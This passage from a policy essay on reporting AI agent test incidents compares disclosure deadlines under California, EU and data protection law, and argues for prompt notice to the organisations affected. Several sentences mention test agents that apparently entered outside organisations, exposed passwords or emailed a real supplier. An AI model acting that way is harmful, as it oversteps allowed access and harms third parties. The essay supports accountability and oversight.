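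Rules elsewhere set reporting deadlines, but they might not have covered these cases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a test that exposed a company's passwords would probably not count. The EU AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it also limits the term to grave harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

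Under both laws, the report goes to public authorities, who may or may not pass it on to the organisation that the agent entered. European data protection law, as adopted in 2016, instead requires an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data to tell its regulator, generally within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. This deadline doesn't help organisations that haven't noticed a breach, like the two that Anthropic reached, because they can't report it until the developer tells them.

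The Australian legislation could close this gap by requiring developers to tell the affected organisation as well as the regulator. The deadline for telling them should run from when the developer first records the incident internally. If it ran from the end of the investigation, a developer could extend it by investigating slowly.

### Early notice with incomplete facts

Anthropic's experience shows that the risk of error in an early notice, which is the usual argument for waiting, is real but tolerable. Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday, began notifying the organisations the following Monday and published its account that Thursday. The account omitted one incident and was wrong about the models' part in the others. The organisations could still act on the warning, because they needed to know that someone had got in and which passwords to change, but didn't need a correct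 explanation of why it had happened.

An early notice should therefore report what people have observed, without trying to explain it. It can also omit unconfirmed reassurance, because "no harm" is a conclusion and the recipient may have better evidence of harm than the sender.

False alarms cost money, so the calculation used to decide when to halt an agent also applies to notices. If a notice costs a supplier £500 in staff time, and a stolen password left in use for a month would cost it £20,000 on average, sending the notice is worthwhile when the chance that the theft is real exceeds 2.5%. The sender should also say how sure it is.

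Telling the public is a separate decision. Google informed the three companies but saw no need for a public statement, because it believed nothing had been harmed. That is defensible towards the companies, which had what they needed. But a testing firm's other customers can also learn from a disclosure, and confidentiality can keep the details from them. Irregular held back its own account until its customers had commented, out of respect for their procedures. A contract can avoid this delay by letting the tester immediately tell all its customers about a fault in its own environment, without naming the customer whose test exposed it.

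An outside organisation affected by a test may need its own notice. For example, a tester's invented supplier might share its name with a real stationery wholesaler, and the test copy of the agent might email the wholesaler to confirm new bank details. Somebody should ring the wholesaler that afternoon on a number from its website and follow up in writing: "Our test system emailed you at 14:10 today by mistake. Please don't reply or change any payment details. We have switched it off. We don't yet know whether it sent you anything else, and we will ring again by noon tomorrow." The message should end with a name and a direct number. If nobody at the wholesaler has acknowledged it by noon the next day, the caller should ask for a director.
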